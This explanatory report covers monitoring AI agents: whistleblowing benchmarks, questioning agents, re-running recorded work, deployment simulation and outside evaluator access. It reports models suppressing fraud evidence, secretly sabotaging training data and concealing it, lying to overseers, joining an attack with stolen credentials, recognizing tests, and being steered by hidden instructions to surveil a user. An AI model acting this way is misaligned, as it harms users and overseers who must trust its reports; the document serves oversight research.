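Interest in AI whistleblowing grew in May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card for its Claude 4 models, a document describing the models and Anthropic's tests of them. Anthropic reported that a model might alert the authorities if a user told it to "take initiative" and gave it evidence of wrongdoing. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test whether other models did the same. According to *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025), SnitchBench helped show that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

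SnitchBench counts how often an agent contacts the authorities or the media in four scenarios involving serious harm. It is a good test of whether a model will ever report someone. A monitor would also want to know how an agent behaves when evidence of misconduct is mixed in with ordinary office files, such as expense forms and parking notices.

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation, with 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, schools and universities, and police forces. Each scenario has five files with evidence of a problem, five routine files, and a contact list that includes internal offices, a government agency and the media. In one, a company's home batteries have caught fire and burned people. An internal memo concludes that the company must report the hazard, but a manager asks an AI assistant for wording that avoids terms such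 as "fire" and "recall." In every scenario, the agent has an everyday task, such as summarizing the files, and can send messages as it works.

Six of the ten models tested sent information about the user to someone else in at least some cases without being instructed to report. Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so at rates between 3 and 30 percent. Other models reported nothing, possibly because of built-in safeguards.

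A low reporting rate in this test may partly reflect good judgment, because the scenarios include dangers to the public, internal matters such as unapproved use of AI, and personal ones such as an employee's plan to change jobs. An agent that reported the battery fires but kept quiet about the job search would be behaving well. Still, a monitor could not rely on agents to disclose a problem if they report anything at all in less than a third of cases.

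Instructions affected reporting far more than the choice of model did. Jeong and colleagues revised the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to an agent, over a few rounds to make the agent report more. Reporting rose from under 10 percent to over 75 percent, and the revisions worked on nearly all the models. They could also make an agent hide its reports from the user. It was harder to control whom the agents reported, and to whom. In several cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from its instructions that the organization was spying on its staff, and emailed outside regulators about that instead.

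An agent's instructions could also lead it to suppress evidence. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 recent models in a scenario where evidence of fraud and harm threatened a company's profits. Most of the models explicitly chose to suppress the evidence, though some strongly resisted. The researchers designed the scenario to draw out this behavior, so the result does not indicate how often agents destroy evidence in ordinary use. It does mean that a monitor should not assume an agent will preserve records just because it has no personal interests.

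An operator can change an AI agent's willingness to report wrongdoing by editing a few paragraphs of its instructions, while an employer can only discourage a person from reporting. If the agents at an AI-run organization report nothing, a monitor therefore has to read their instructions before concluding anything from that.

### Silence on the message board

The attack on Hugging Face gave hundreds of agents something to report, though nobody designed it as a test of whistleblowing. According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack accelerated, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in.

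A few agents held back to some extent. The one that recognized the activity as malicious took no part in it. Another found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials for other parts of the attack.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for any agent that had thought of telling a person. It found ten possible cases, of which three to six were genuine, or less than half a percent of the transcripts. In each genuine case, the agent considered the idea briefly and then dropped it.

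An AI analyst identified the main reasons from the agents' written reasoning. One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and concluded that this was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone. One recognized a serious security breach at Hugging Face and asked whether it could notify somebody, then answered, "No user." Neither it nor the others looked for another route. Some agents took their concerns to the message board as if it were a proper authority. When one of them saw a private key exposed in some logs, it called on the board for urgent containment, which alerted the group that was probably responsible.

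The search may have missed some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was reading about agents of its own kind, and an agent could have had doubts that it never wrote down. An attempt to contact a person would be easier to spot because it would normally leave an action in the transcript, but many transcripts had gaps.

The agents' situation accounts for some of the silence. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet, no user was waiting for their answers, and their task was to capture a flag. Jeong and colleagues gave their agents a list of contacts, and some used it without being asked. The two cases differ in too many ways to credit the list alone, but an AI developer could easily test its effect by giving half the agents in a run a tool that sends a message to a named person. If those agents still reported nothing, the lack of a channel would not be the main reason for their silence.

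### Asking an agent about its own conduct

A monitor who cannot expect agents to volunteer information can still question them. Questioning an agent differs from the interviews at Volkswagen because a model normally keeps no memory of a task beyond the text it can still read. If the monitor asks as soon as the task ends, the agent can consult the whole record, including its own reasoning. If the monitor gives the transcript to a new copy months later, that copy reads about the events as any outsider would, though it may be good at guessing how a similar model reasoned. Without a transcript or notes, the model can only make up a plausible answer.

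The wording of the question matters too. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog looked for models that secretly sabotage AI research when they object to an experiment. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro took a set of numbers that a training process needed, replaced them with zeros, and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when the researchers asked it directly to vouch for what it had done. Several other models also made changes without permission, but disclosed them.

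A monitor could build such questions into the end of every task. "Did you replace or edit any input?" is better than "Did everything go well?" because the monitor can check the answer against the files. But an agent may still answer a direct question falsely, as the vending agent did when it made up a pricing team.

A monitor therefore needs to know how often an agent conceals a breach when questioned, and how often it admits to one that never happened. In an invented example, an agent completes 1,000 tasks and breaks a rule in 20. When questioned after each task, it admits 16 of the 20 breaches and wrongly confesses after 2 percent of the other 980 tasks, or about 20. The monitor receives about 36 admissions, of which 16 are real. Checking 36 tasks is easy, so the false admissions do little damage as long as someone checks them before anyone acts on them.

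The denials are harder to use. About 964 tasks drew a denial, and four of those denials are false. A denial lowers the chance that a given task involved a breach from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent, which is a useful result from one question. But the four hidden breaches are unlikely to be a random sample of all breaches. An agent that deliberately deceived a customer has more reason to lie to the monitor about it than one that forgot a form, so the most serious breaches may be among the denials.

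To measure these rates, the monitor would need some tasks with a known breach and some known to have none. The tasks without a breach matter because an agent may agree with an accusing question to please the person asking. If it confesses to tampering with a file that nobody touched, its other confessions deserve less weight. The rates would apply only to the kinds of breach tested, and only if the agent did not realize it was being tested.

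Confession could still become more useful with agents than it is with people. A fraudster who confesses may lose a job and go to prison, which helps explain why confessions exposed so few of the frauds in ACFE's survey. An agent faces no penalty for admitting a breach unless its training or instructions impose one. An operator might impose one unintentionally, for instance by giving a lower score to every task in which the agent reported a mistake. A monitor should ask what happens to an agent's admissions and whether anyone uses them in training.

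### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred witnesses

A monitor could easily put the same question to a hundred agents, but matching answers from copies of one model would be weaker evidence than matching accounts given separately by a hundred employees from different departments. The copies have the same weights and often the same instructions, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

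Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, *r*, which here describes how far the witnesses' errors go together. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Suppose each of *n* witnesses estimates some quantity, such as the number of refunds that an agent refused last month. Each estimate has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely it scatters around the true figure. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*, so more witnesses make it steadily more precise. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

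σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The effective number of witnesses is the number of unrelated ones whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 copies and a correlation *r* of 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 10 copies count as | 100 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as |
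|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula is exact for averages of estimates but only a rough guide for testimony about who did what. A monitor could estimate the correlation by asking copies questions with known answers. Suppose each copy gets 20 percent of the answers wrong. If their errors were unrelated, two copies would both be wrong on 4 percent of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). If they are instead both wrong on 12 percent, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5.

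The agents on OpenAI's message board show how a shared error can look like strong evidence. A monitor who interviewed hundreds of them would have heard repeatedly that a grader would read their transcripts, but OpenAI was not using one. Shared weights were only one cause of the error, because the agents had also read the same paper about the test and discussed it with each other. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood one another's messages at once, even when the messages seemed to give too little context. They suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

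Human witnesses influence each other too, because colleagues talk. But a large workforce usually includes someone who was on leave at the time, dislikes the manager or trained in a different field, while an AI-run organization may have nobody like that.

Copies are more useful when they have seen different things. Early on, some agents on the board suspected that running out of memory was resetting their computing environments. Other agents then reported resets without heavy memory use, and the theory lost support. These agents thought in similar ways, but each had made its own observations. A monitor should therefore count separate observations rather than copies that agree. On questions of judgement, such as whether a sales practice was fair, another hundred copies would add very little. A model from a different provider would add more, though its errors may also overlap if the two companies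 trained on similar material. A customer or a bank record would be better still.

The similarity of copies also helps a monitor in one way. If one copy lies in answer to a certain question, other copies with the same instructions probably would too, whereas one human manager's dishonesty does not show that the others are dishonest. A monitor who finds one such lie by a copy therefore has reason to recheck every answer of that kind.

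### Should agents have a duty to report?

Developers or regulators could require agents to report serious wrongdoing. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a Substack essay, argues for something similar. Agents inside a company can already read its files and internal messages, and those that check other systems can read the logs of both people and AIs. In the essay's example, an agent discovers that its user has switched off alerts about unauthorized access and set up an unexplained way to send data out of the company. The agent reports the evidence through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user.

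The argument is stronger in an AI-run organization, where there may be no employee to notice the missing alerts. The attack on Hugging Face also supports it. One agent's refusal to take part did not protect the company, because hundreds of others carried on. A report to a person on the first day might have protected it. The agents gave two reasons for their silence, that reporting was not their task and that there was nobody to tell. A duty to report and a channel for doing so would have addressed both.

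The most direct objection to whistleblowing by AI agents is that they may make false accusations. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic as writing in 2025 that whistleblowing by Claude was "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information. An agent often sees only part of a matter. It may read a worrying memo without knowing that the legal department has already dealt with the problem, and it may have no way to ask.

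Even a careful agent would make many false accusations if it handled enough work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents carry out a million tasks a month, 100 of which involve a real crime. If they report 90 of those crimes and wrongly report one in every thousand innocent tasks, they will make about 1,000 false accusations, each of which might name an innocent person. A monitor's staff might be able to sift through the roughly 1,090 reports a month, but a police force could not if it received that many from every company in a city.

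Outsiders could also exploit the duty to report. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal got a vending agent to act on forged board papers. A competitor could similarly send a purchasing agent convincing forged evidence that its employer was paying bribes, and the agent would then accuse its own employer. Human informants also receive forged documents, but they can call a colleague before they go to the authorities, and a forgery that fools one employee may not fool the others.

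The loss of users' trust is harder to measure, and it could defeat the purpose of the duty. People who expect an agent to report them will tell it less and move sensitive conversations elsewhere, so the monitor would have poorer records. A demonstration by Jeong and colleagues gives them some reason to worry. An imaginary doctoral student asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, for a summary of outstanding work. The student's supervisor had added a hidden instruction to pass the summary on, along with anything about "career growth opportunities." The agent found a job offer among the student's files and told the supervisor about it. The researchers had to revise the instructions only a few times to get this result. They know of no case of such surveillance outside experiments, but an employer could use the same ability to find out who is talking to a union or to the monitor.

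On this evidence, a general duty to contact the authorities would probably do more harm than good. A duty limited to a monitorship avoids many of the problems. The settlement could name the monitor as the only recipient and restrict reports to the kind of misconduct that led to the case. The agent would send the relevant files, say where it found them and leave the monitor to judge guilt. Staff and customers would know about the arrangement in advance. The monitor could check a report against bank records or with the people involved before anyone suffered for it, which also gives some protection against forged evidence.

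The narrower duty still depends on instructions that the organization controls. Its principals could delete the duty, quietly add exceptions, or have agents send the monitor so many trivial reports that a serious one went unnoticed. The settlement would have to forbid such changes and let the monitor see the instructions in use. The monitor would also need to occasionally place known violations among the agents' ordinary work to test whether the agents report them. If they don't, the monitor can ask the principals to explain, and the principals can still lose money or go to prison.

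## Re-running recorded work to test whether a system has changed

If someone has kept the model and the record of a decision, a monitor of AI agents can give the model the same instructions, files and messages again and see what it does. The model normally has no memory of the first occasion, so this comes closer to repeating the decision than Thompson could get with Volkswagen's engineers. He could ask them whether they would cheat again, but he could not put them back in 2006 with the same deadline and the same engine, and they would remember the scandal.

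### Reading, re-running and changing one thing

In the earlier example, a purchasing agent must get a second quotation for large orders and starts splitting them into small ones. The simplest check for a monitor is to read the transcript. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents' work that offers this check, which it calls forensic replay, for every recorded run. Some software goes further and plays the run back. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) rebuilds each step exactly from the stored replies of the model and its tools. Playback can show that the record is complete, but it cannot show what the model would do now, because the model never runs.

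The transcript may show that the agent complained of delays in its notes shortly before it split an order, but it cannot show that the notes caused the split. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of how reading transcripts can mislead. In a collection of 24,000 recorded test runs, about 85 percent of the successful attacks on agents arrived in replies from online services. About 85 percent of the test tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure is not evidence that agents are especially gullible about such replies. A monitor who finds that most breaches involve one supplier should likewise check what share of orders goes to that supplier.

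A monitor can learn more by running the model again from a saved point. The software in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the earlier steps from the log and the files to their saved state, then lets the model continue live. Suppose the monitor does this 100 times from just before the split, and the agent splits the order in 60 of those runs. The monitor then knows that the agent had a strong tendency to split the order at that point, but still does not know why.

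To find the reason, the monitor changes one thing. If it deletes the notes about delays and the agent now splits the order in only 10 of 100 re-runs, the notes were a cause. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) makes this kind of comparison at a single decision, because full re-runs of a long task can diverge for unrelated reasons. *ReplayRCA* (2026) changes an action and, as a control, also replays the agent's original action through the same restart procedure, in case restarting alone affects the result.

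Small changes can have large effects. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were presented as coming from a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own reasoning. The timing of a change matters too. If the purchasing agent has already sent half of a split order when its notes are deleted, its altered history will not explain that order. To measure the notes' full effect, the monitor should restart the agent before it places the first half.

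### What a re-run needs

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists what an investigator must specify before repeating an agent's work. The table adapts this list to a monitorship and adds the agent's memory.

| What the monitor needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | Another version has different weights and may decide differently |
| The instructions and tool definitions | A few changed paragraphs can reverse an agent's behavior |
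| The agent's memory at that moment | Later notes would give it knowledge it did not have |
| The results its tools returned | Prices, emails and search results shaped its decision |
| The software around the model | This turns the model's text into actions and decides when a run ends |
| A stand-in for the outside world | The agent may ask something that it did not ask the first time |

Stored tool results are enough to re-run a task only while the agent repeats its old requests. If it contacts a different supplier, someone has to decide what that supplier would have answered. The monitor could let the agent use live tools, but the agent would then be working with today's prices and could place real orders.

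An omission from the saved state can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed procedure in place of a model, so that any differences had to come from the environment. Five restored copies of each situation always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The final result was still the same in every case. The saved state lacked the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position, every copy matched the original. A monitor should therefore compare re-runs with the original run as well as with each other, and should compare the steps as well as the outcome.

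The organization must also have kept the right records before the monitor arrived. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. In its example, an agent tries to send an email, a control blocks it, and the agent gets human approval for a changed version. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent evaded or respected the control. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators.

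### Why the same situation gives different answers

Even a complete record does not guarantee the same answer, because models generate text partly at random. A fixed random seed should in principle remove this variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. Differences also accumulate, because each reply affects the next request. In the hosted test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had diverged from the recorded run, so there was no original step to compare them with.

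A monitor therefore has to decide what counts as doing the same thing before estimating how often an agent does it. One of the agents in Khatchadourian's study handled faulty financial data. It reached the same decision in all three trials on 84 percent of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. In one case it quarantined a record with a negative price all three times but called the tool for alerting a person only once. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference, which matters if people are supposed to hear about such errors.

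An organization could also make its corrected agent look steadier by running fewer trials. If an agent gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, three trials will all agree 73 percent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), while eight trials will all agree only 43 percent of the time.

### OpenAI's production evaluations

The largest published test of this approach comes from OpenAI. Its researchers called the method "production evaluations" in December 2025 and now call it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes it in detail.

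The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and a model OpenAI has not yet released writes the next reply. Another model grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool results or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations, so anyone with access to the data can test the forecast.

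The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes, the researchers fixed the forecasts they would test. They studied the earlier models retrospectively.

#### What it predicted and what it missed

The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right for 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error of all the forecasts at a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was especially close. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, the researchers forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207.

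The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate later measured was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Many rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

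That mixed result should make a monitor cautious about small improvements. If a corrected agent's measured breach rate falls by a tenth, test error could easily account for the change. A fall of four-fifths would be harder to explain by test error, though an error as large as the one for calculator hacking could still produce it.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They found this by running GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations, where the misbehavior rates should have matched those in real use. A monitor should likewise re-run the old system on its own records before testing any correction. If the old purchasing agent split 15 percent of large orders in reality but splits only 2 percent in re-runs, the re-runs are poor evidence about the corrected agent.

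#### Could it work for agents?

The main study covered only one reply at a time and left out business customers and coding agents. Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. To simulate them, the researchers took about 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff and had another model invent the tool results. They gave this model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A separate model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, that figure was 11.6 percent.

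The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had records that outsiders lack. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and their errors were about 37 times larger in the categories closest to agents' work than in the others. A monitor should therefore insist on the organization's own records.

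### An invented before-and-after test

Suppose a monitor draws a random sample of 200 large-order situations from the purchasing agent's records. The monitor re-runs each situation once with the old agent, which breaks the quotation rule in 30. The organization then rewrites the instructions and clears the misleading notes. When re-run on the same 200 situations, the corrected agent breaks the rule in 6. These figures are invented.

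The breach rate has fallen from 15 percent to 3 percent, or by 12 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, so the monitor calculates the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the test:

√(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 0.028

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 6.5 to 17.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The formula treats the two sets of re-runs as separate samples. Since both sets use the same situations, comparing them situation by situation would usually give a somewhat narrower interval.

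The calculation also assumes 200 separate situations. If the monitor had used only 20 and re-run each one ten times, the results within each situation would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 within situations, the 200 re-runs would be about as informative as 54 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.5 to 22.5 points. Adding situations usually improves the estimate more than adding repetitions.

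The monitor needs to re-run the old agent as well as the corrected one, even though it already has the old agent's transcripts. Suppose the monitor selected 200 occasions on which the old agent broke the rule, and the corrected agent broke it on only 120 of them. The correction might not have caused any of this 40 percent drop, because the old agent might also have broken the rule on only 120 if re-run, since some of the original breaches were chance events that would not recur.

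#### New situations and longer chains

If the re-runs are faithful, the test shows that the correction works on large orders like those in the records. A breach rate of 3 percent may still be too high, because an agent that handles 10,000 such orders a month will break the rule about 300 times.

The test cannot show how the agent would handle kinds of orders that are not in the records, such as an emergency purchase during a strike. The corrected agent may also create new situations. For example, it might always obtain a second quotation but start accepting forged ones. The organization could make the test even less informative by adjusting the agent until it passed on those 200 situations, so the monitor should keep the selection secret and draw new situations for each review.

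Recorded failures can still be used to improve how a system behaves in new work. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, and reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use. But even a large test can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

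Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent makes 50 decisions in a task and each has an independent 3 percent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. A test of single decisions would not show one breach making the next more likely, or the agent noticing and repairing its mistake.

Groups of agents are even harder to re-run. A monitor could re-run one agent from OpenAI's message board and hold everyone else's messages fixed, but once that agent wrote something different, the recorded answers would no longer fit. The monitor would have to re-run the whole group, and each run would be only one observation of the group's behavior, even with 1,200 agents in it. If the agent that first asked for help stayed silent in the re-run, the group might never form, so its absence would be weak evidence that a correction had worked.

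### Does the model know that it is a test?

A re-run is also misleading if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it, a recognition researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a study with tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. When Williams and colleagues later gave these tests to GPT-5.2, the model reasoned explicitly about an evaluation in 27 percent of the runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

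This remains a problem in 2026. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often recognize evaluations. The evaluations it covers include the kinds that developers now report in system cards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

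Recognizing a test does not always change behavior, though. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent under different conditions of observation. It also cites a finding that models' explicit remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. But OpenAI writes that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a monitor would have to measure it in the agent under review.

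Recorded work helps because it contains few of the usual clues that a system is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into real use and evaluations. It classed 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent in every group of traditional tests. These simulations covered ordinary chats, and an agent might still notice an invented reply from a supplier or a date that does not match its files. To check for this, the monitor can compare the re-runs with a random sample of live work from the same month. If the corrected agent breaks the rule in 3 percent of re-runs but 10 percent of live orders, either it recognizes the test or the re-runs are unrealistic.

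Employees also behave better when a monitor is watching, and Gallo and colleagues found that violations return afterwards. But customers benefit from the employees' better behavior while it lasts. If an agent behaves well only in re-runs, nobody benefits, because it may be breaking the rule in live work on the same day. Telling agents that a monitor reads their live transcripts might improve their live work, but the monitor would then be unsure how they behave when unobserved.

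### Retired models and a changed world

Re-runs become harder over time because providers withdraw old models. OpenAI had already deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack when the outside researchers arrived. Without the old model, a monitor can compare the corrected agent only with old transcripts, and cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the correction and how much from the re-run. A hosted model may also change while it is still available. *NovaFabric* therefore treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

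The outside world changes too. Suppliers raise prices, websites disappear and people answer the same email differently the second time. Some events, such as an attack on another company, should not be repeated with live systems. The monitor then needs a simulation, and its results become less certain as the agent moves further from the recorded events.

Prosecutors could reduce these problems by asking for the first re-runs as soon as misconduct comes to light, before anyone corrects or retires the model. The results would give a later monitor a baseline, and a preserved copy of the model would let the monitor test explanations nobody had thought of at the start. An organization that rents its model would need the provider's help to preserve that copy.

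## What access outsiders are asking for, and what they have been given

Much of the evidence a monitor of AI agents would need, such as old model versions and the agents' reasoning, belongs to companies that can refuse to share it. On 28 July 2026, METR, the nonprofit whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published a proposal for the access outside investigators should have. AI companies, Illinois and the White House also set out terms for outside scrutiny during 2026, but none of these terms include everything METR asked for.

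### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an article in The Decoder, reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such cases at the large developers, including some in which agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

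Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards in place. They would also examine how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR then wants to know what caused the behavior, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, encouraged it. It also wants to know whether the developer's planned remedy would remove that cause.

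METR asks for complete transcripts, or for the environments in which the agents worked, so that investigators can reconstruct events. Investigators could answer many of the factual questions from complete transcripts. METR also asks to interview staff, who may know things that no transcript contains, such as why somebody switched off an alarm.

A transcript cannot show whether an agent would have gone further, so METR also asks to test every model involved by running it in similar situations. If an agent stole the answers to a test, investigators could leave a file of customers' passwords in the same place and see whether it took that too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also supports follow-up work, because a harmful action does not prove that a model has harmful aims and researchers who looked further into alarming behavior have mostly found innocent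 explanations. An agent that deletes a log may be hiding something or obeying a badly worded instruction to save space. Investigators could change the instruction and run the agent again to find out which.

Answering the questions about causes requires access to the training data. METR proposes searching it with prompt-based classifiers, which are AI models that answer a written question about each record, such as "Does the agent send messages through a channel nobody approved?" The answers would show how often the behavior occurred in training and, if the records include scores, whether it was rewarded. OpenAI has offered an explanation of this kind for its agents' message boards, but outsiders have not been able to check it.

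METR would also like ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data, trains the model again and compares the results. If a behavior disappears, the removed data probably helped cause it. Repeating a large training run is expensive, so a developer might test a smaller model instead, but that would be weaker evidence about the original.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The forms of access that The Decoder lists do not include the power to stop agents.

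The July proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings, according to METR's *Updates* page. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October METR asked developers to permit private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's own reports show how openness about redactions can work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, the four participating companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were good.

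OpenAI has allowed less freedom. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

### Records that someone must keep

Access is of little use if the firm has not kept the records. A reasonable minimum is the logs and system details that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, plus a record of attempts that a control stopped, such as the blocked email in Nian and colleagues' example. For the purchasing agent that splits its orders, the firm would have to keep a record of each order, the quotation rule in force that day, the tool that placed the order and anyone who approved an exception. The missing timestamps in the Hugging Face transcripts are a reason to record the time of every action as well.

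The agents must also be unable to rewrite the log. In a post of 6 October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as carefully as their most security-critical systems, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence. One protection is to copy each entry immediately to a store where the agents can add entries but not edit or delete them.

Software can make later changes to a log detectable too. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry changes every hash that follows. A monitor who receives the latest hash on Monday can detect on Friday that somebody has rewritten Monday's log. A matching hash proves only that Monday's log has not changed since then, so it would not reveal that the agent had made up a safety inspection in the original entry.

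### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

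Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR, whereas prosecutors have to approve a company's choice of monitor. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to models and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as promising to describe the limits of its access in its report.

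Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval, but they see less. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

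Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture raises more doubt about independence. Evaluators should not, for example, own shares in the developer or receive funding from it, according to criteria reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic will pay directly for work by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

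Nothing in the reported terms requires Anthropic to act on a bad finding. METR can publish it, and customers, investors or regulators may respond, but METR cannot require a change or prosecute anyone.

#### What METR has produced so far

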